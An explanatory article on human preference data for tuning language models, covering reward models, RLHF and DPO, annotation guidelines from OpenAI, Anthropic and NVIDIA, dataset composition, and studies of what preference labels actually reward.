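# Human preference data for training language models: what it measures, what it costs, and AI judges as a substitute

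## How a language model learns from comparisons

To create human preference data, a person reads two answers to the same request, usually both written by a language model, and marks one as better. AI developers collect thousands of these comparisons and use them to tune the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

This tuning comes late in a model's training. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, only teaches a model to predict the next word in a text. Developers then usually train the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before they train it on comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two reasons for using comparisons: nobody can write a formula for what people want from an answer, and people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

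### From one comparison to a tuned model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred answer. A preference dataset is a collection of such pairs. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes the color to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff".

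Both answers can come from the same model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. An annotator, a person paid to compare or rate answers, reads both answers and picks A.

Tuning needs a verdict on every answer the model produces along the way, which is far more text than people could read. So developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts what annotators would choose. It is usually a language model whose last layer, the one that picks the next word, has made way for a small layer that outputs a single number. Prompt and answer go in and a score comes out. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

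P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these chances because only the gap matters, so a score on its own means little. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public preference datasets in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon. The preferred answers averaged about 17 in one dataset and about −4 in another, and the team warns against ranking the datasets by these averages.

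Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula gives high probability to the choices annotators made. For each pair, the penalty is −log P(chosen answer preferred). The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the sky answer A one point above B, and 1.31 if it scores A one point below B, which leads to a larger correction. Over thousands of pairs, the model learns whatever features winning answers tend to share.

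*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the template for this method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. In a test with held-out annotators, reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of people whose labels they had trained on and about 70% of the choices of people whose labels they had not. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, about 73%.

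The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers subtract a penalty from the score as the model drifts away from its starting point:

reward = r(answer) − β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model could start producing kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or settle on a few high-scoring answers and repeat them. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. At OpenAI, contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters tuned this way to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The textbook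 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams usually update the preference data and the reward model repeatedly rather than making a single pass.

There is also a route that skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known mathematical fact: for any reward r, one can write down exactly which model the penalised training above is aiming for. Turning that equation around gives the reward in terms of the model:

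r(answer) = β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, and it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between their scores. The formula for the annotator's choice then contains only the language model's own probabilities, so developers can train the model directly on the pairs, as if it were a classifier. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the reinforcement-learning version and was much simpler to run. The choice of method makes little difference to what preference data measure. Both methods learn from the same pairs and assume the same formula, so neither can recover a distinction that is missing from the labels.

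Preference training is now used for less than it was in 2022. The Rufus-Air recipe has eight stages, and programs that check answers supply the reward for mathematics and coding. Instruction following has a separate stage, in which a language model grades answers against written criteria. RLHF comes last, to shape "open-ended quality where no hard verifier exists". Chang and colleagues at Amazon tried including instruction-following prompts in that final stage but gave up because the reward model was unreliable at judging whether an answer met complicated constraints. In this recipe, at least, preference labels therefore matter most for stories, advice and explanations, where good writing is important. The final stage raised the model's win rate in creative writing against an older GPT-4 from 38.6% to 53.0%, with an AI model judging each comparison, but the vendor's own tuned version of the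 same base model scored 60.3%. Chang and colleagues say they have not tried a reward model tuned for style.

### What a label can reflect

The label in a preference pair records which answer the annotator chose, but not the reason. The annotator who chose answer A about the sky may have valued its accuracy, completeness, more formal tone, or just the absence of "and stuff". Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) remark in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that the reason is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person choosing.

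Researchers can estimate the reasons behind choices from many comparisons. Hou's team analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. They found that citing one standard deviation more than the rival answer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while drawing on more varied sources raised it by 1.8 points. Effects of that size can be detected only across many comparisons and don't explain any single choice.

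At least five different qualities can decide a comparison. The sky prompt separates them:

| Quality | What it covers | An answer that fails on it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the content is true | A graceful sentence explaining that the sky reflects the sea |
| Obedience to the instruction | Whether the answer does what the prompt asked | An accurate explanation that runs to three paragraphs |
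| Presentation | Surface features: length, headings, lists, tone | One accurate sentence under a bold heading, split into bullet points |
| Fluency | Grammatical, natural text, as a native speaker would write it | "Sky is blue because air is scatter more the blue light" |
| Prose quality | Style, voice, originality and economy in text that is already fluent | "It is worth noting that the sky's blueness is, in essence, a fascinating result of scattering" |

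Linguistic quality is how well a text is written, regardless of whether it is correct. It consists of fluency and prose quality. Presentation, such as headings and bullet points, is separate, because a reader can see it without reading the text, and a well-formatted answer can still consist of dull sentences.

For some prompts, the responses don't differ in most of these qualities. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a leading model of early 2025. Both poems are fluent and follow the prompt, and there are no facts to get wrong. Someone who prefers one is judging the writing, or perhaps the rhymes or the length. Yet the label has the same form as the label on the sky pair, and a reward model trained on both has to fit them with a single score.

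Some datasets record more than which answer won. OpenAI's contractors also marked whether an answer failed to follow the instruction and whether it made things up. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the MultiPref dataset, in which annotators gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but neither list of criteria includes prose quality.

Researchers can also ask annotators to explain each choice in writing. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected such explanations and trained a model to write one before naming the better answer. The model chose correctly 88.1% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while a version trained to name only the winner reached 90.0%. The written reasons are useful to someone studying the data, but they did not improve the predictions in this experiment.

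### Rankings and ratings

Annotators can rate answers or rank them. A rating is a score for one answer on its own, such as 4 out of 5, while a ranking puts answers to the same prompt in order. Lambert reports that common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information.

Wang's team at NVIDIA collected both ratings and comparisons on the same answers. Annotators first rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which answer was better and by how much, with no option to call a tie. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.90). But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons reveal differences that are too small to show up on a five-point scale, and differences in prose between two competent answers could easily be that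 small.

The form of the question also determines how many comparisons an annotator's response provides. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares two public datasets. In PRISM, users score every answer from 1 to 100, which ranks the answers and gives a margin for each pair. Four answers scored this way give up to six usable pairs. In Community Alignment, users only pick the best of four answers, which gives three pairs because the order of the other three is unknown. Some recent protocols also don't ask for scores. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had at least three annotators choose between two long reports and add a sentence or so of explanation, and used the majority choice.

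A ranking is only relative, so the preferred answer may still be wrong. Training also often discards the strength of the preference. Early work at Anthropic collected ratings on an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a win or loss for training. Keeping the strength can help a little. When Wang's team gave strong preferences more weight in the penalty, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 91.5% to 92.7%.

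Weak preferences are unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs where one answer had seemed much better. Wang and colleagues also filtered their data, discarding 10% of tasks because the annotators disagreed too much and another 22% because their choices averaged out to no preference. Such filtering makes a dataset more reliable, but it also removes close calls, which probably include many pairs in which both answers were correct and only the writing differed.

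### Whose answers, whose labels

Preference data are on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the model that acts.) Models differ in their phrasing and typical mistakes, and a reward model is most accurate on the kind of text it was trained on. If annotators compared answers from another source, the reward model's scores may be unreliable once tuning begins.

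In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on volunteers' rankings of answers written by other volunteers. These reward models did not bring the uniform gains that OpenAI had reported, and the team suspects that the human-written answers were part of the reason. *RewardBench 2* (2025) offers more direct evidence that a mismatch with the model being trained does harm. Reward models that were built on a different base model, or trained on prompts unfamiliar to the model being trained, scored well on the benchmark and were good at picking the best of several finished answers, but they lagged behind when used for reinforcement learning. On-policy data, which come from the model being trained, also go out of date because each new model writes a little differently, and this adds to the cost of human labels.

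The labels come from three main sources. Paid annotators, usually hired through a contracting firm, follow written instructions. Product users supply labels when they choose between two answers in ChatGPT or vote on Arena, a public website for comparing models. AI judges are language models that compare or score answers in place of a person. Training on their judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models.

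In narrow cases, a developer can label a comparison without a human or AI judge. If a prompt demands an answer in lower case, the developer can sample one answer to the prompt with that demand and one to the prompt without it, then use a few lines of code to check which answer complies. This works for following instructions and for some kinds of correctness, but no such check exists for prose quality, so people and AI judges have to assess it.

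Outsiders can inspect little of this data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them, though the lecture version has the softer "very few". OpenAssistant is arguably an exception, since in 2023 it released its volunteers' rankings, its guidelines and the resulting models, although the ranked answers were written by humans. The evidence on what preference labels measure therefore comes from public datasets, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, and from published studies. The private data behind the leading commercial models may well look different.

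## What annotators are asked to judge, and on which prompts

Before annotation begins, the developer decides which criteria annotators should apply and which prompts to include. Both decisions limit the information in the labels. If annotators are told to ignore typos, few labels will depend on typos, and a reward model trained on data with no stories will have little basis for judging stories.

Most companies keep their annotation instructions private. OpenAI and NVIDIA have published theirs in some detail, and Anthropic has described part of what it told its workers.

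### The written criteria

Ouyang and colleagues asked OpenAI's contractors to judge answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first when the contractors labelled training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final tests of InstructGPT, "since this is what we really care about".

The published instructions come from the final tests. They define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. Their first example of helpful behaviour is "Writing in clear language", followed by answering the question the user meant to ask. In borderline cases, contractors had to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Good customer-service writing is clear and brief but doesn't need to be original.

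Anthropic relied on its workers' intuitions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) argues that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. The company told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The team guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would be better judges, so it assessed workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, and not on how often they agreed about which answer was better.

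NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come with much longer guidelines. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated individual answers. HelpSteer2-Preference added comparisons of the same answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) then collected about 40,000 new comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to follow the earlier criterion when two conflicted. Under clarity, the last criterion, annotators should favour answers that are easier to understand or "generally better written". This is the most direct reference to prose in any of these documents. If the prompt asks for a format, such as a table, omitting it counts as a failure to follow instructions.

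Under the same guidelines, annotators use these criteria to grade the strength of a preference. They should choose "slightly better" only if the answers do not differ in instruction following or correctness. They should choose "much better" if only one answer is correct, or if the answers differ greatly in readability and formatting. In one example, the prompt asks for a list with lower-case letters as item markers. One answer uses capitals and also gets some facts about respiration wrong, so the other is "much better". When NVIDIA gave strong preferences more weight in training, it multiplied the penalty by 1, 2 or 3 according to these grades, so a pair that differed only by slightly better phrasing had a third of the weight of a pair in which one answer had a factual error.

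The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines begin with overall helpfulness, followed by correctness and completeness, and then coherence and clarity, which includes formatting. Within correctness, following instructions comes before factual accuracy, and getting the main request right matters more than the number of mistakes. If someone asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer with the right winner but the wrong date and city should beat one that gets only the winner wrong. Annotators may use small grammatical errors and typos to break a tie, but they should otherwise ignore them unless they seriously affect readability. A single checkbox covers "awkward phrasing / formatting issue", so a tick could refer to a clumsy sentence or a broken list.

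| Dataset | Criteria | Order of priority | Where language quality appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness | Helpfulness first for training labels; truthfulness and harmlessness first for final tests | Clear language is one example of helpfulness |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (2022) | Helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness | Only honest answers count as helpful | Anthropic expected people who wrote well to judge better |
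| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, plus a safety check | None: annotators rate each one separately | Coherence covers clarity and consistent style |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | Instruction following, correctness, formatting, clarity | As listed | Under clarity, the last criterion |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, verbosity, complexity | As listed, with verbosity and complexity mainly as tie-breakers | Under coherence; small grammatical errors only break ties |

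Wang and colleagues justify collecting human preferences for HelpSteer3 partly on the grounds that no program can check a story's creativity, pace or plot. Yet none of their five criteria names these qualities. Annotators can still consider them under overall helpfulness, which includes "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet", but the guidelines do not explain how to recognise them. By contrast, Wang and colleagues note that OpenAssistant's ratings covered creativity and humour as well as helpfulness.

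The recruitment rules for HelpSteer3 follow a similar pattern. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge answers in languages other than English. The general pool, which handled everything else, had no comparable requirement, and NVIDIA did not recruit separate writers or editors. Annotators did judge style in code, where they had to check whether programs contained enough comments and followed established coding styles. Programmers already have documented conventions for both, so these are easier to put into a guideline than good prose is.

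### The five HelpSteer ratings

HelpSteer2 gives the best public evidence on how these criteria relate to each other, because annotators scored every answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- **Helpfulness:** the overall quality of the answer and how well it gives the user what they were looking for.
- **Correctness:** whether the answer is true and covers everything the prompt required.
- **Coherence:** whether the answer is clear, easy to follow, free of repetition, and consistent in content and style.
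- **Complexity:** how advanced the language is, from words a child understands to the vocabulary of an expert.
- **Verbosity:** how long and detailed the answer is, given what the prompt calls for.

Complexity and verbosity describe an answer without grading it, so a high score is neither good nor bad in itself.

Two examples from the guidelines show how the same response can score differently on different attributes. In one, a user asks whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" gets full marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" loses a point only for helpfulness, presumably because the user wanted a yes or a no. In the other example, a user asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema. An answer that calls the condition a sign of a tainted body and soul and recommends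 spiritual guidance scores 0 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness, but 3 out of 4 for coherence.

Wang and colleagues report the following figures for the dataset. The correlation measures how closely each attribute follows helpfulness, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For agreement between annotators, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

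| Attribute | Average score | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

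Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two ratings have in common. In this dataset, helpfulness shares about 89% of its variation with correctness, 25% with coherence, 3% with complexity and less than 1% with verbosity. Helpfulness and correctness overlap so much partly because "correctness" includes doing everything the prompt asked. The same person also gave both ratings, so some of the overlap may come from a single overall impression of the answer.

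Annotators may care about coherence even though it correlated less strongly with helpfulness. Most answers were already close to the maximum coherence score, so coherence scores varied about half as much as correctness scores. A quality that barely differs between answers cannot explain much about which ones annotators prefer. In the original HelpSteer dataset, whose answers came from a weaker model, coherence averaged 3.30 and had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, compared with 0.85 for correctness. As models improved, incoherent answers became rare, and correctness became what separated good answers from bad ones.

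The coherence scale also doesn't capture some differences in prose quality. An answer gets all 4 points if it is perfectly clear, consistent and easy to follow, and both a vivid paragraph and a flat one can meet that standard.

The low correlations for complexity and verbosity show that longer answers did not generally get higher ratings, which is what the team wanted. Length may still have affected ratings, because a correlation only measures straight-line relationships. If people prefer answers of medium length, both very short and very long answers will score badly, and the correlation can still be low.

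NVIDIA combined the five predicted ratings into a single reward, after searching for the weights that gave the best results on RewardBench. For a reward model built on Llama 3 70B, the weights were 0.8 for correctness, 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.55 for complexity, 0.45 for coherence and −0.4 for verbosity. The weight on coherence therefore depended partly on the choice of benchmark. Two of RewardBench's four main categories test safety and reasoning, where the better answer is usually the one that refuses appropriately or gets the mathematics or code right.

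### Which prompts go in

The prompts also determine which qualities can affect a comparison. Two eulogies can differ in style much more than two correct answers to a question asking for a country's capital.

Over 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users shared their conversations. Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, because their annotators were English speakers in the United States without programming expertise. They then sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled equally from each. They also used a language model to score each prompt's complexity by the number of requests and constraints it contained. They sampled equally from each complexity level, except that the highest got double weight. The dataset therefore probably has a larger share of prompts with many requirements than ordinary conversations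 do, and answers to such prompts can fail to follow instructions in more ways.

HelpSteer3's annotators had to skip some kinds of prompts, including requests for answers of more than 2,000 words and requests for violent, sexual or profane content, even in fiction. The guidelines give the example of a novelist who asks what a hero would need to build a makeshift bomb. These rules are sensible for safety and practical reasons, but they exclude long-form writing and much dark fiction.

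Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five open preference datasets that developers often use for direct preference optimization. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, assign every prompt to one of twelve kinds of task. One of the datasets, Code-Preference-Pairs, consists entirely of code. The largest categories in the other four, along with editing, were as follows:

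| Task | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Editing | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

These shares are approximate because a model assigned the categories and each prompt could have only one. For instance, 5.2% of HelpSteer2's prompts were labelled as coding, although its creators had tried to filter code out. Even so, requests for information are the largest category in all four datasets, and creative writing never reaches 10%. Together, the five datasets contain roughly 440,000 pairs before duplicates are removed. About 37% of those pairs concern mathematics or code, and about 8% concern creative writing.

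Most of the five datasets are 96–99% English. TuluDPO, the largest with about 273,000 pairs, is roughly 88% English, and most of the rest is in French and German. In HelpSteer3-Preference, which was not among the five, about a fifth of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published a breakdown of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model. It gives some indication of what people want from language models, because most of the prompts came from customers trying early versions of the model. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the prompts, brainstorming 11.2% and rewriting 6.6%. Only 15% were questions. One illustrative prompt for the largest category is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal.

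This comparison is rough because the breakdown dates from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT, and use has surely changed since. "Generation" is also much broader than creative writing, because it can include any text a customer wanted written. Brainstorming and rewriting, which are easier to match with the newer study's categories, together made up 17.8% of OpenAI's prompts, compared with 3.6% to 8.2% in the four general datasets. Writing-related tasks thus seem to be less common in open datasets than they were among early customers' requests, though this evidence cannot show how large the gap is today.

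Developers have a practical reason to keep such a mix. Djuhera and colleagues tested the five datasets on 14 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code. None measured the quality of writing, so a dataset with better prose would not have scored higher unless it also improved accuracy or instruction following. They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the best parts of the five. After filtering, they added back more high-scoring pairs, including information-seeking and reasoning prompts meant to strengthen instruction following. Creative writing fell from 9.7% of the first version to 8.8% of the final one. UltraMix beat TuluDPO on most of the benchmarks with 30% fewer pairs.

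### Pairs that a program can label

Developers can also add pairs that a program labels, such as one answer that follows an instruction to write in lower case and one that does not. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with "g". The developer asks for one poem with this rule and one without it, stores both under the prompt that contains the rule, and labels the first as preferred.

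In Lambert's example, GPT-4.5 begins the first poem with "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and the second with "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". The second poem loses because its first sentence starts with the wrong letter, and nobody has to read either poem to tell. Lambert thinks the poem that follows the rule is also the better one. Another reader might disagree, but the label would stay the same because it doesn't measure which poem has the better images or rhythm.

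Similar methods work wherever a program or a known solution can show whether an answer is correct. In mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the losing versions are working programs with bugs deliberately inserted. Lambert writes that pairs built from this kind of structure have far more applications outside academic research than pairs based on general quality.

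Checking answers with a program scales easily. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) generated 48,000 prompts by combining 23 constraints that a program can check. They produced candidate answers both by sampling complete answers and selecting among them, and by using a tree search that tries different continuations of a partial answer. Because each prompt could contain several constraints, the program could grade answers more finely than pass or fail. "Quality" here means how well an answer satisfies the constraints.

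Kim's team found that pairs with a large difference in quality generally worked better than pairs with a small one, although a mixture often worked best. Prompts of moderate difficulty led to better results across other tasks. Pairs in which both answers began with the same words gave small but consistent gains. Developers can control all of these features when a program does the grading, but it would be much harder to obtain 10,000 pairs of stories that differ in prose quality by a chosen amount.

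The number of these pairs matters because standard training weights every pair equally, whoever or whatever labelled it. After filtering, HelpSteer2-Preference contained 7,118 human-labelled pairs. If a developer added one automatic pair for each of Kim's 48,000 prompts, 87% of the combined dataset would be about checkable constraints. The human judgements about clarity and style would then make up a much smaller part of what the reward model learned from.

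Developers can limit this dilution by giving human labels extra weight or by keeping the two kinds of training apart, as Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe does. Automatic pairs don't help a reward model judge prose, but they need not make it worse at that task.

### Why accuracy comes first

There are good reasons to put accuracy ahead of style. If someone asks why the sky is blue, a clumsy but correct answer is more useful than a well-written wrong one. Early models also made so many basic mistakes that correcting them was the obvious priority.

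Accuracy is also easier to define. To use an example from Wang and colleagues, a guideline can tell annotators to check whether an itinerary lasts five days, is set in Portugal and includes plenty of surfing. An equally specific test for a good sentence is hard to write. Vague criteria cause problems even when the subject is important. OpenAI at first asked contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the text, so it switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content.

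Annotators can also check facts. NVIDIA encouraged its annotators to search the internet when they were unsure, but forbade them to consult language models. A reviewer can repeat the search to show that a careless label was wrong, but can only offer a second opinion on which of two well-written poems is better. Errors in code may be even easier to spot. When Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs with an independent reward model, its scores matched the existing label in only 70–80% of cases in the four general datasets, but mismatches were less common on code. They suggest that missing features and syntax errors are clearer signals for both people and reward models.

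Agreement between annotators shows the same pattern. In the first round of HelpSteer2, it was 0.47 for correctness and 0.17 for coherence. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the agreement measure tends to be low when nearly all the scores are the same. But complexity scores were almost as tightly bunched as coherence scores, and agreement on them was still higher, at 0.29.

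Developers often treat disagreement as a fault in the data. For HelpSteer3, as for HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues excluded comparisons on which annotators disagreed widely, reasoning that this suggested the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. Agreement among the remaining labels was very high, at 0.89. Excluding such comparisons is reasonable when one annotator has overlooked an error. It is less suitable when careful readers disagree about style, since their strong and opposite preferences may accurately reflect what people think.

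Agreement on writing can improve, however. NVIDIA and its contractor clarified the HelpSteer2 guidelines, including whether ratings of coherence should consider earlier parts of a conversation, and removed unreliable annotators. They also kept only the three most similar sets of ratings for each answer. Agreement on coherence rose from 0.17 to 0.39 before the final filtering. Some of that gain came from discarding outliers, but it suggests that clearer definitions and better-trained annotators could also make judgements of writing more consistent.

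As models improve, more comparisons depend on the lower-priority criteria. An annotator following the NVIDIA guidelines rarely needs to consider the writing unless both answers are correct and follow the instructions. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the annotator then compares formatting first, then clarity, and prefers the shorter answer if everything else is equal.

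## What the labels turn out to reward

NVIDIA's guidelines put accuracy ahead of style, but annotators do not always follow guidelines, and visitors voting on a public website have none. Researchers therefore have to infer what preference labels reward from patterns in the choices themselves. They find that careful annotators penalise factual errors much more than clumsy writing, while less careful ones miss many of the errors and favour answers that look accurate because they are long, well organised and confident.

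### Reading preferences off the labels

Most studies of preference data start with a suspicion, such as that people like long answers, and test it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used an algorithm to find the differences between answers first, and only then checked which of them predicted the labels. They studied seven datasets:

- votes from Arena
- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data
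- PRISM and Community Alignment, in which annotators start conversations about values
- Reddit comments, with upvotes deciding the winner
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety
- the preference mixture behind the open model Tulu 3

The method has four steps:

1. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. The result captures how the two answers differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.
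2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to rebuild each difference from a fixed set of components, or features. Movva's team allowed 32 features per dataset, with only about four active for any one pair. With so few available, each feature tends to match something people can recognise, such as the use of emojis.
3. Name the features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the two answers apart. A second model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description. The team kept a feature only if these marks correlated with its values.
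4. Test whether each feature predicts the label, using a logistic regression that also accounts for length:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)

The feature's value is positive if answer A shows more of it and negative if B does, so b measures how strongly annotators favoured the feature among answers of similar length. The team also converted b into a change in win rate. On Arena, for instance, headings, lists and bold text raise an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points.

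Across the seven datasets, 160 features passed the naming test, and 98 of them predicted the labels. To see how much these features missed, the team compared them with a reward model trained on the same labels. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of what the full embeddings achieved. The share was 93% on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where most of what drives the choices remains unexplained.

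Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. Their explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random.

### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A preference is measurable if the answers in a dataset differ in the relevant way. It is expressed if that difference also predicts which answer people chose.

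A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a dataset has ten pairs. Each pair has one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and all the answers are equally fluent. Annotators choose the accurate answer eight times. A model with one weight for accuracy and one for fluency then looks like this:

P(accurate answer preferred) = sigmoid(accuracy weight × 1 + fluency weight × 0)

The best accuracy weight is 1.39, because sigmoid(1.39) is 0.8. The fluency weight could be 0, 5 or −5 without changing any prediction, because it is always multiplied by zero. These annotators might care a great deal about fluency, but a reward model can't learn whether they do from these choices.

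If the accurate answer is also the more fluent one in every pair, both differences equal 1, and the data determine only the sum of the two weights. A weight of 1.39 on accuracy and 0 on fluency fits exactly as well as 0 on accuracy and 1.39 on fluency. To separate the two weights, a developer needs some pairs in which the less fluent answer is the accurate one.

In an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error while another group rated their overall quality. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A regression gave fluency a weight of zero in predicting the ratings, but only about 1% of the texts contained fluency errors. The researchers expected fluency to matter in general, but their texts had too few of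 these errors to show it.

In Movva's results, fluency appears as a feature in only one of the seven datasets, the Tulu mixture. The answers there differed in "coherent, fluent language" in 10% of pairs, and the more fluent answer's win rate was 43 points higher, the largest effect in that dataset. However, an AI judge supplied Tulu's labels. Fluency may be absent from the other six datasets because the answers in each pair were equally fluent, which would fit the high coherence scores in HelpSteer2.

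Prose quality could still influence the labels in all seven datasets without this method detecting it. Embeddings mainly represent meaning, so a vivid paragraph and a flat one with the same content may have almost identical embeddings. Few of the 160 features come close to describing prose quality. One of them, "imaginative, descriptive narrative prose" in Tulu, lowered the win rate by 4 points, but it describes a kind of writing, not its quality.

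The way developers generate answers largely determines what a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start "values-guided" conversations. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and varied in tone, style and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to reflect different values. These answers differ in what they recommend, such as luxury or budget options, but their style is fairly consistent. A developer who wants to measure preferences about prose would have to generate answers that differ in prose.

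### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Across the datasets, people fairly consistently prefer answers that address the question directly and answers with structured formatting. Most other preferences depend on the dataset.

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | Arena | +19 |
| Narrative prose instead of lists | Community Alignment | −48 |
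| No headings, lists or bold text | Tulu | −13 |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| Neutral tone without profanity | HH-RLHF | +14 |
| A definitive answer | Reddit | +8 |
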